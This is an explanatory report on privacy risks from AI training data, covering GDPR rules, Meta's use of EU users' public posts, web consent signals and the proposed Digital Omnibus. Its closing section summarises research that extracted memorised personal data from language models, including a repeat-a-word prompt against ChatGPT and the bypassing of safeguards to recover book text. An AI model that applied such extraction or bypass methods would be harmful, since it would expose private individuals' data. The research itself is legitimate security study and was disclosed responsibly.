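# Privacy risks from data collection for AI: misuse, unauthorised access and unclear ownership

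## Personal data, consent and privacy harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data, much of it about people. A learning algorithm adjusts a model until it captures the patterns in a large collection of examples, which can include photographs, medical notes, social media posts and recorded voices. Organisations then apply the finished model to more data about people, for example to recognise a face or guess who will miss a loan payment. Training and using models both give organisations reasons to gather information they would otherwise have no use for. People can suffer when someone steals their data or when a model guesses wrongly about them, and they may also object to a use they never agreed to, whether or not it harms them.

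### From collection to sharing

An organisation that builds or runs an AI system collects personal data, trains a model on it, uses the model on new data, stores what it has and shares some of it with others. These stages overlap. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how iRobot, which makes household robots, hired gig workers to label audio, photos and video from its machines for use as training data. Some of the workers leaked pictures online. Preparing the training data also meant showing strangers the inside of people's homes.

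A model generally performs better when trained on more examples, so extra records are valuable even when nobody has a particular question to answer with them. South Korea's Ministry of Justice tried to build a system for screening travellers using photographs of over 100 million foreign nationals who had entered through the country's airports. Lee and colleagues see little reason to collect data on that scale without software to sift it.

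Developers also benefit from keeping data, because they can reuse a dataset for another model or product. For instance, the dating site OkCupid approached the startup Clarifai about face recognition, and Clarifai used OkCupid's pictures to build a service that estimated people's age, sex and race. If a dataset leaks, the harm falls largely on the people it describes, who have no say in how long it is kept.

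### One record in four forms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. The opening chapter, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces as *Chapter I*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Data Protection in Luxembourg* that a phone number or location data is enough to make someone identifiable, even without a name.

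Take an invented patient, Anna Weber, and what a hospital might hold or release about her.

| Form | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Anna Weber, born 14 March 1981, 7 Mill Lane, Leeds |
| Special category data | Anna Weber, born 14 March 1981, 7 Mill Lane, Leeds; epilepsy, diagnosed 2019 |
| De-identified data | Patient 48213, female, born March 1981, Leeds; epilepsy, diagnosed 2019; admitted 3 May 2025 |
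| Anonymous data | 310 women aged 40 to 49 in Yorkshire went into hospital with epilepsy in 2025 |

A person's name and address are personal data. If their file also mentions epilepsy, it contains special category data, which the law protects more strictly. This category covers data about health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

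De-identified data consists of records about individuals with names and other direct identifiers removed. These records can often still be linked to the people they describe, which is called re-identification. A colleague who knows a patient's approximate age and the day she went into hospital may be able to identify her record from those two facts alone. The Enterprivacy Consulting Group's one-page summary of *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, gives the example of a researcher who linked medical files to the governor of a US state using only date of birth, zip code and gender.

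European law has no separate category for such records. The nearest term is pseudonymisation, which means processing data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information that the organisation keeps separately, such as the hospital's list matching patient 48213 to a name. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the EU's Court of Justice affirmed in September 2025 that pseudonymised data counts as personal data in certain circumstances.

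Data protection rules do not apply to anonymous data. The test is whether someone could identify the person using "all means reasonably likely to be used", a phrase DLA Piper quotes from the GDPR's preamble. Nobody could identify Anna from a count of 310 women. Whether someone could identify a patient from a row of hospital data depends on what other information is available, which changes over time.

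### What the GDPR asks of an organisation

The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the data controller, and it is legally responsible for that use. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as a hospital's cloud host, is a processor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to controllers outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor people's behaviour there.

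Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a controller must collect data for a specified purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Secondary use is any use for a purpose other than the original. The Enterprivacy summary of *A Taxonomy of Privacy* includes the example of the US government using census data, collected to apportion congressional districts, to find and intern people of Japanese descent during the Second World War.

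The GDPR allows controllers to reuse personal data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the controller considers how closely the two purposes are related, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use might affect them and what safeguards exist. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if the controller protects people's rights, and it lets researchers keep identifiable data for longer. How much this helps AI developers depends on whether training a model counts as scientific research, which is unclear when a company plans to sell the model.

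Two more rules conflict with developers' incentives when training AI models. Data minimisation requires a controller to hold only the data it needs for its purpose, and storage limitation requires it to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as it needs to. A developer can argue that a good model needs a great deal of data, and if a regulator accepts this, neither rule restricts the developer much.

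The controller also needs a legal basis, and there are six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or under official authority
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so failing to object is not consent. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Withdrawal works well for a mailing list, where the sender deletes the name and stops sending letters, but less well for AI training, because the developer may already have trained the model by the time someone withdraws.

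Legitimate interest is a legal basis that allows a company to use personal data without asking for consent. The use must be necessary for the company's interest, and the person's own interests and rights must not override that interest. Meta relies on this basis to train AI on public posts. Companies commonly combine it with an opt-out, meaning they use the data unless the person objects. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks.

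The GDPR prohibits processing special category data, such as health data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. These include explicit consent, medical care and data that the person has "manifestly made public". A hospital can therefore use a patient's diagnosis to treat her, but an AI company that found it on the web could rely on the exception for public data only if it showed that she had published it herself.

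In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to EU data rules, including a new definition of personal data that would have affected pseudonymised records. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The member states would keep the existing definition, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They also added safeguards to a proposed exception that would let organisations process sensitive personal data when developing and operating AI systems. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree a position.

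### United States law

The United States has no general equivalent. Its best-known privacy rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), and they are narrower than many patients suppose. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces them, the rules bind only health care providers that send information electronically in certain standard transactions; health plans, including insurers and public programmes such as Medicare; clearinghouses, which convert health data between formats; and contractors that handle health information for any of these, called business associates.

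So the protection depends on who holds the record. Suppose Anna lived in Ohio and copied her diagnosis from the hospital's website into a seizure diary on her phone. HIPAA would cover the hospital's copy but most likely not the app's, unless the app's maker worked for the hospital or insurer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, tells app developers that this is true even when the information came from an organisation covered by HIPAA.

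Other federal laws do apply to the app. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer who promises secrecy and then sells the data may be breaking the law. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires most health apps outside HIPAA to notify users of a breach, which includes sharing identifying health information without the user's authorisation. A separate children's privacy law requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service aimed at under-13s collects their personal information. These rules are weaker against a developer who describes the sharing in its terms and has users click to accept them than against one who misleads people.

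State laws partly make up for the lack of a national consumer privacy law. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and nearly half the states had something similar by 2026, according to *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026). These laws apply to residents' data even when it crosses state borders. Most exclude small businesses, many exclude non-profits and universities, and all exempt data covered by federal statutes such as HIPAA. Experts considered a national law highly unlikely to pass in 2026, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), published by the news site StateScoop.

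### Control and contextual integrity

The consent rules reflect a common idea of privacy as control over information about oneself. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a rival account, contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has norms about who may pass on what information to whom. Under this account, passing information on violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it.

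Anna's seizure diary shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose its terms permit sharing with "commercial partners", she reads them and ticks the box, and the app then sells her diagnosis to a car insurer. If privacy is control, she exercised it and lost nothing she did not give away. A defender of that view can say the tick was not a real choice, but that makes the argument about the quality of her consent. Under contextual integrity, the ticked box matters little. She gave the information to manage an illness, and it reached a company that sets drivers' premiums, which is not where health information normally goes. Each account reaches the opposite verdict if a hospital reports a measles case to public health officials without asking the patient. The patient has no control, but the disclosure follows medical norms.

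Neither control nor contextual integrity gives a complete account of privacy. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) argue that control is mostly fictional in practice because people can't realistically refuse digital services, consent notices wear them down, and they cannot control how a data broker uses a file once it has one on them. They object that contextual integrity deals poorly with facts a system infers from other data, which is much of what AI does, and that because it relies on norms, it cannot condemn a harmful practice that has become normal. Posting family photographs online, for example, was an established habit long before anyone could turn them into fake pornography.

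One proposal is to ask directly what harm a use of data can do. In the accompanying survey, 400 college and university students judged 14 possible harms from AI that infers personal traits to predict who will drop out of a course or whom to hire. The students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation from the use of demographic or personality data, though far fewer considered that data private. The survey recorded expectations rather than actual harm, but its results fit poorly with the idea that people mainly want to keep certain facts secret.

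### Kinds of harm in reported incidents

Solove's 2006 taxonomy is similarly practical. It sorts privacy problems into 16 kinds under four headings: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives. Lee and colleagues used it as a baseline for privacy before modern AI and asked what AI had changed. They drew on a public database of AI controversies, compiled from journalists' reports, which held 1,049 cases in August 2023. They discarded cases that did not involve AI or a privacy risk to users, checked a sample of those without a privacy label, and were left with 321 incidents.

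The incidents fell into 12 kinds of privacy risk. Four of the kinds on Solove's list, including blackmail, did not appear, and two others always occurred together. The incidents also included one kind missing from his list, physiognomy, which is the attempt to infer character or sexual orientation from a face or voice. An incident can count under several kinds.

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Incidents | Effect of AI |
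|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Disturbing someone's solitude | 160 | Worsens |
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording someone | 150 | Worsens |
| Exclusion | Giving people no notice of, or control over, the use of their data | 149 | Worsens |
| Identification | Linking data to a particular person | 124 | Creates new forms |
| Aggregation | Combining data to infer more about a person | 49 | Creates new forms |
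| Disclosure | Improperly sharing a person's data | 45 | Both |
| Secondary use | Reusing data for another purpose without consent | 39 | Worsens |
| Physiognomy | Inferring character from physical traits | 27 | Creates |
| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive data easier to reach | 23 | Worsens |
| Distortion | Spreading false information about a person | 20 | Creates new forms |
| Exposure | Revealing nudity or similarly intimate matters | 17 | Creates new forms |
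| Insecurity | Protecting data carelessly | 17 | Worsens |

AI creates new forms of privacy harm mostly through what models can do, such as recognising a masked face or generating a fake video. It worsens older harms largely because it needs so much data.

Lee and colleagues found that AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 92.8%, and had changed nothing in the remaining 7%. But in 76 of the 149 exclusion cases, a company used people's data without telling them, as it could have done with ordinary software, so AI made no meaningful difference. The same was true of 12 of the 17 insecurity cases, where somebody had left a system badly protected. Adding up the counts for every kind of risk gives at least 133 out of 820 that AI left unchanged, about 16%.

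The sample is also biased, because cases enter a database of AI controversies when a journalist thinks the AI is the story. This partly explains the high share of incidents in which AI mattered. The sample also omits undiscovered harms and everything since August 2023. The two researchers who sorted the incidents agreed closely on the kind of risk in each one, but they decided by discussion whether AI had created or worsened it, so that judgement is less firm. Lee and colleagues warn against treating the collection as representative of all possible risks.

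### What users complain about

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) draws on users' posts rather than news reports. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts dated January 2025 to June 2026 for those describing harm from AI, or real distress at the prospect of it. They found 575,000 such posts, of which about 74,000 concerned privacy.

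The filter was deliberately loose. In a check of 100 posts, 30% of those the model had flagged did not belong, though a later sorting step removed some of these. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than the public. The figures therefore don't reliably show how common each harm is, and a post about a feared leak is not evidence that a leak happened. But the complaints are more specific than the categories experts tend to use.

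The model sorted the privacy posts into four groups. One is about leaks of personal information. A user who had treated a chatbot as a therapist deleted the account and chat history but remained terrified that the conversations would come out or reach the police. Others worried about doctors typing patients' details into AI tools. Another group is about business secrets but also includes personal data. For example, a junior employee fixing a database query pasted more than 200 customer records, with phone numbers and purchase histories, into a chatbot. Posts about surveillance describe smart speakers that comment on the owner's mood and people who left jobs over monitoring software.

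The remaining group is about consent to training. Users wrote that they were horrified to find that a company was training models on their data, and many could not work out how to refuse. Some had turned the setting off, but a software update switched it back on.

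## Meta's use of public posts to train AI

Since May 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has trained AI models on what adults in the EU post publicly on both sites. Its legal basis is legitimate interest rather than consent, and anyone can object by filling in a form. Before it could start, Meta had to pause its plans, negotiate with a regulator and win in court, so Meta and its opponents have set out their arguments in more detail than in most disputes over training data.

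### From the first announcement to the Cologne ruling

In spring 2024 Meta told European users that a new privacy policy would let it train AI on their public posts, photos and captions from 26 June. noyb, an Austrian campaign group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the data protection authorities of 11 countries. It objected that the policy covered years of old posts, that the term "AI technology" could mean almost anything, and that users had to give reasons on a form if they wanted to object. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so its main regulator under the GDPR is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC asked Meta to wait, and Meta announced a pause on 14 June.

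Meta's policy was already in force in Brazil when the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company on 2 July 2024 to stop training on Brazilians' posts or pay a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The authority doubted that Meta had a valid legal basis, thought it too hard for people to find out about the training and refuse it, and worried about children's data. It lifted the ban on 30 August without requiring Meta to ask for consent, after the company promised to notify people by email and in its apps, simplify its opt-out form and leave out under-18s for the time being.

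The Irish talks took longer. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), describes this kind of supervision as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries and intended to influence a product before its launch. The DPC also asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for a common view. The Board responded in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. Freshfields (2025), a law firm whose account favours Meta, writes that the company meanwhile developed the right to object and introduced technical measures to de-identify the data. In April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May, about a year later than planned, and would exclude private messages between friends and family.

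noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, and the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, and Meta began training four days later. By then the DPC had taken a favourable view, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), though Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical. The judgment is final, but heise online's *Urgent decision* points out that the parties can still bring a full case. Judges in urgent proceedings decide quickly, on a provisional view of the facts, so the ruling is weaker support for Meta than a judgment after a full trial would be.

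### Interest, necessity and balancing

The three steps of the legitimate interest test cover the company's interest, its need for the data, and the balance between that interest and people's own interests and rights. The EDPB applied these steps to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on 7 July, apply them to web scraping, the use of automated tools to copy material from websites. The draft excludes an organisation's use of its own data, so it does not cover Meta's training on posts from its own platforms, but it shows how the Board now reads the test.

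Most developers can probably show a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Opinion 28/2024 gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users, and a commercial aim does not in itself rule an interest out. noyb complained that Meta's purpose was unclear, because nobody can assess a plan to develop "AI technology" without knowing whether the result will be a translation tool or an advertising system. The Cologne judges nevertheless accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose. Under the 2026 draft, even a general-purpose model with no fixed end use can qualify, according to *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, a guide by the law firm REVERA.

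Meta argued that it needed Europeans' posts because a model for Europeans has to learn their dialects, humour and local knowledge. The judges accepted that training needed large amounts of data, that Meta could not reliably anonymise all of it, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. noyb replied that rivals had built better models without data from social networks. Whether the posts are necessary depends on what the model is for. Posts from Naples, for example, probably help a chatbot follow Neapolitan slang, but they do little for one that writes code.

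The amount of data Meta takes also matters. In its draft, the EDPB asks developers to define narrow collection criteria and to consider replacing personal data with synthetic (artificially generated) data. Meta took the public posts of all adults who had not objected, regardless of when they were posted. If the Board applied its scraping standard to Meta's own platforms, the company would have to explain why a smaller or more recent selection was not enough.

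The two sides disagree most about the balancing step. The Cologne court held that Meta's interest prevailed, noting that Meta had told users about the plan the year before and that they could object. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* lists precautions that help a scraper pass this step. They include opt-out tools and pseudonymisation, both of which Meta used, as well as filtering, publishing a list of the sites scraped and measures against memorisation, which is a model's retention of particular training examples.

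However, the test also depends on what people could reasonably have expected. Somebody who posted wedding photographs in 2012 had no reason to expect that they would be used to train AI, and under Opinion 28/2024 a notice in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create that expectation. The Hamburg commissioner accepted that Meta could lawfully use posts published after it announced its plans in mid-2024, and the court allowed it to use older posts as well.

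The court's treatment of sensitive data is harder to defend. The judges held that users who post about their own health, for example, on a public account have manifestly made that data public, so the GDPR's exception to the ban on processing it applies. But if a man posts that his sister is starting chemotherapy, she has not made that information public herself. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges thought, though they were not entirely sure, that the ban would apply to her data only once she asked for its removal from the post or the training data. To ask, she would have to know about the post and its use in training.

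noyb also drew a comparison with advertising. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2023 that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalise ads without consent, so why should it be able to train AI that way? The General Court of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) announced a similar ruling in December 2026. Meta had failed to show that less intrusive means would not do, and users could not reasonably have expected the company to use their data for such advertising without their consent.

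Meta's defenders can argue that targeted advertising profiles each person and acts on the profile, whereas training looks for patterns across everybody's posts. The Cologne judges thought it unlikely that any particular person would suffer a specific disadvantage. This distinction is reasonable if the model keeps only general patterns, but researchers have got models to reproduce personal data from their training sets.

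### Whether the opt-out gives people a choice

Meta does not claim that its users consented, but the court gave weight to their right to object when it balanced the interests involved. It therefore matters whether people can use that right in practice. They can if they hear about the training, understand what it involves and can refuse, and if refusing has an effect.

Meta notified its users through the apps or by email, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*. This is more than most scrapers do. The EDPB's draft accepts that a scraper may not have to inform people individually if that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. But users may not have read Meta's emails, and people without an account received nothing, even if their names and faces appear in other people's posts.

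McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy policies of all the sites they visited, once each. Reading a single notice about one use of data takes much less time. Judging what a model might later do with a post is harder, and a reader cannot learn this from the notice because the developer doesn't know either.

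In 2025, Meta dropped the hurdle to objecting that it had set in 2024 and said it would honour every objection. People rarely use opt-outs, though. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that only 0.23% of American web adverts in its data were shown to people who had used an icon on adverts to opt out of targeting, although Americans express strong privacy concerns in surveys. A low opt-out rate is poor evidence of what people want, because the design of the choice affects the result. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) varied the cookie notices on a German website for more than 80,000 visitors and found that position, wording and highlighted buttons had a large effect on what people chose. In a survey that noyb commissioned in 2025, only 7% of German users of Meta's services wanted it to train AI on their data. noyb is a party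 to the dispute, but even a much higher figure would be far from a majority.

Opting out protects people least when they appear in other people's posts. Meta warns on its privacy pages that it may still use information about people who have objected if someone else posts a picture of them or mentions them in a caption. The Cologne court recognised that such people can neither make the post private nor object. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court decided that Meta's interest still outweighed theirs because the interference was slight and Meta had taken precautions. The court may be right about that, but it cannot count the opt-out in Meta's favour for these people, because they have no way to use it.

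Like withdrawing consent, objecting also has no effect on models that Meta has already trained. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that what a model has learned is hard to remove, but criticises it for setting requirements that don't always take this into account. The dependable way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. If the developer has released the model for download, as Meta did with its Llama models, it also cannot recall the copies.

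### Consent signals on the open web

Meta knows who its users are, but a developer who scrapes the web has to rely on signals from websites. The most common is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the automated visitors it wants to keep out and the pages they should avoid. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB suggests excluding sites that clearly oppose scraping. A missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent, as Secure Privacy's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* notes, but the file and other barriers such as login walls count in the balancing step.

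*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such signals reach CommonPool, a dataset of captions and web addresses for 12.8 billion images. The DataComp project compiled it from a public archive of web pages. Because the dataset doesn't include the images themselves, anyone who wants to train on it has to download them again.

The researchers studied the English-language part of two samples, in which 4.8 million and 47.7 million images were still available. They searched captions, metadata and text inside the pictures for copyright notices, and checked 955 random images by hand for watermarks. They also read the terms of service and collected the robots.txt files of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, about 45% of the total.

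About 2.6% of the images carried a copyright notice. The share was nearly identical in the two samples and scales to about 122 million images in the whole collection. The three searches for copyright notices mostly found different images, so a developer who checked only captions would miss most of the images with notices. Watermarks appeared on 106 of the 955 images (11%). Among images from the top 50 domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from sites that also prohibited use for AI outright.

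The robots.txt files show which visitors the sites wanted to keep out.

| Automated visitor | Images from sites that name it | Share from sites that ban it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl, the web archive) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | 100.0% |
| Googlebot-Image (Google image search) | 224,268 | 0.0% |
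| Any visitor not named separately | 475,139 | 3.9% |

The owners of these sites were happy for them to appear in image searches but did not want AI companies to copy them. Their bans don't stop developers who download the images in CommonPool, because by default those developers don't identify themselves as AI companies. The archive behind CommonPool respects robots.txt, but the researchers suspect that many sites banned it only after it had copied their pages. CommonPool still sends downloaders to those sites.

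The 60% figure covers fewer than half of the images and is based on the terms of the company that stores each picture, which is often a hosting service rather than the site that published it. The signals are also poorly suited to a study of privacy, because photographers add watermarks and webmasters write robots.txt files, while the people in the pictures have no control over either.

Even owners with a legal right to opt out have struggled. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt their work out of data mining, except when the mining is for scientific research. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit whose image collection overlaps heavily with CommonPool, for using one of his photographs. He lost in 2024 and again on appeal, according to *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

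### Whether to ask everyone

Lee, Hong and colleagues favour an opt-in system, under which developers could use only what people had agreed to share. Most of the public seems to agree. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether companies should be able to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners. The respondents were recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey exchange site, so they do not represent any country's population. The question was also about copyright, and people might answer differently about their own posts.

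Solove doubts that asking people for consent would help. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that privacy consent is mostly a fiction. The American approach assumes people agree if they keep using a service or fail to opt out, but neither is evidence of agreement. The European approach requires a clear yes, but companies can pressure or manipulate people into giving it, and even experts cannot fully foresee what an algorithm will do with their data. People also cannot deal sensibly with requests from thousands of organisations. Solove proposes that this kind of consent should give a company only a weak, revocable licence, and that the company should have duties such as respecting people's reasonable expectations and not exposing them to unreasonable risk.

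Developers object instead that asking everyone for consent would make training impossible or leave them with a biased sample. The first part holds for scrapers but not for Meta, which can ask every user who logs in. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that the EDPB thinks consent will probably be unavailable to scrapers, because they have no relationship with the people concerned and often can't identify them. Some training is also possible without scraping at will. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) trained models only on public domain and openly licensed text, and these roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 models of similar size from two years earlier. An open licence settles the copyright, but it doesn't mean that everyone mentioned in the text agreed to its use.

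Medical research gives some support to the worry about bias. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their records and found that about two thirds of 161,604 patients agreed. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, income or health, though in no consistent direction. If only 7% of Meta's users opted in, they would probably be even less representative. Training a chatbot does not require a representative sample in the way a medical study does, but it requires enough text in each language, and an opt-in might produce very little Maltese. Loakman and Lin add that requiring permission could favour companies in countries with looser copyright rules.

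If Solove is right, his argument also counts against noyb's remedy, because people would click away a pop-up asking for consent to AI training, as they already do with many others. Somebody other than the user would then have to decide whether the use is acceptable. Balancing under the GDPR already works this way if a regulator or court examines it closely. In Meta's case, that examination consisted of private talks with the DPC and a ruling in urgent proceedings.

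### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to reduce the uncertainty by changing the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data rules, included a new article confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*.

Member states rejected the new article in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft of 21 May brought back wording to the same effect, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. The provision appears as Article 88bis in the position the Council adopted on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package as a whole, Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

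What the article would change is disputed. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) says AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already and the article would write this contested practice into law. The article refers to the existing legal basis, and the right to object would remain. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, said in February 2026 that the addition was unnecessary for much the same reason.

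noyb thinks it would do far more. In noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, the group argues that companies would no longer have to show that their interest outweighs people's rights, because the law would presume it. The rule would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. noyb dismisses the safeguards that the Council added as references to duties that companies already have. Whether it is right depends on how courts would read the article. If they still carried out the balancing step in each case, Meta's position would be much as it is now. If they treated the outcome as settled, people challenging a company would lose their main argument.

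Supporters of lighter rules are dissatisfied too. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the member states for moving much of the reform into EDPB guidance and recitals, the explanatory passages of an EU law, which are not binding in the same way as its articles.

The GDPR changes are not yet law because the European Parliament still has to agree to them, though the part of the package that postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's political groups were far apart in early October. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

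## Experiments that extract personal data from language models

Language models keep some of their training text word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, so the risk to individuals may be greater than the Cologne judges assumed. Since 2020 researchers have measured how much the models keep and how easily an outsider can extract it.

### Why a model keeps some text word for word

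A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. General patterns of language are enough for most of these predictions, but no pattern predicts the last six digits of a phone number, so the model can only learn to predict them better by storing them.

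A language model can store a few documents exactly even if, on average, it predicts new text as well as the text it was trained on. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model could meet its training objective perfectly by memorising what follows every passage. Training sets are far too large for that, and models predict new text almost as well as their training text, so many researchers had assumed that large models memorised almost nothing.

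In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what raises the rate at which language models reproduce their training text. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens, about 25 words.

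The models were more likely to reproduce a passage when the Pile contained more copies of it, and they rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. Each tenfold increase in a model's size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages it completed. Longer prompts also increased this share. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given a 50-token opening and 65% when given a 450-token one. The sample deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages, so these figures show the effect of each factor, not the share of the Pile that a model memorised. For the largest model, the researchers estimated that share at 1% or more.

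Some passages, such as a list of consecutive numbers, are easy to complete without having seen them. The researchers therefore gave the same test to GPT-2, a model trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Extracting personal data can require a long prompt, which protects people but also makes leaks harder to find. An attacker who needs several hundred words of a document to get the phone number that follows them often has the number already. But a developer who tests a model with short prompts will miss much of what it has stored.

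### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages. In the 2020 experiment, Carlini and colleagues used the largest version to generate three sets of 200,000 texts, then looked for passages to which it assigned suspiciously high probability. Some text is easy for any program to predict, so they compared GPT-2's scores with those of smaller models and a file compression program. If a passage was easy for GPT-2 to predict but not for the other program, GPT-2 had probably memorised it.

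"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" reports that researchers checked 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, by searching the web and asking OpenAI to look in the training data, and found that 604 were memorised. Of these, 46 named individuals who were not in the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already on public web pages, but the person had shared them as a contact for a software project, and the researchers argued that repeating them in an unrelated setting violated contextual integrity.

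Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, drop its chat style and produce raw text. The model then copied training data about 150 times as often as in its usual chat style. Prompts that worked well on other models had almost never got it to copy long passages from the web. Chat assistants had seemed safer because developers train them to hold a conversation and decline certain requests.

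"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" (2023) describes how researchers got ChatGPT to output its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. With $200 of queries, they collected more than 10,000 unique passages, which they confirmed by matching them against nine terabytes of web text. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained real details that also appeared in the web text. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The prompt worked only on that model, but the experiment showed that chat training could hide memorised text without removing it.

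### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In the most successful runs they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, but only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of the Anthropic and OpenAI models but not the other two. Most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. The experiment shows that commercial models can memorise very long passages, but it is probably a poor guide to the extraction of personal data, because a famous novel is copied and quoted online far more often than most people's phone numbers.

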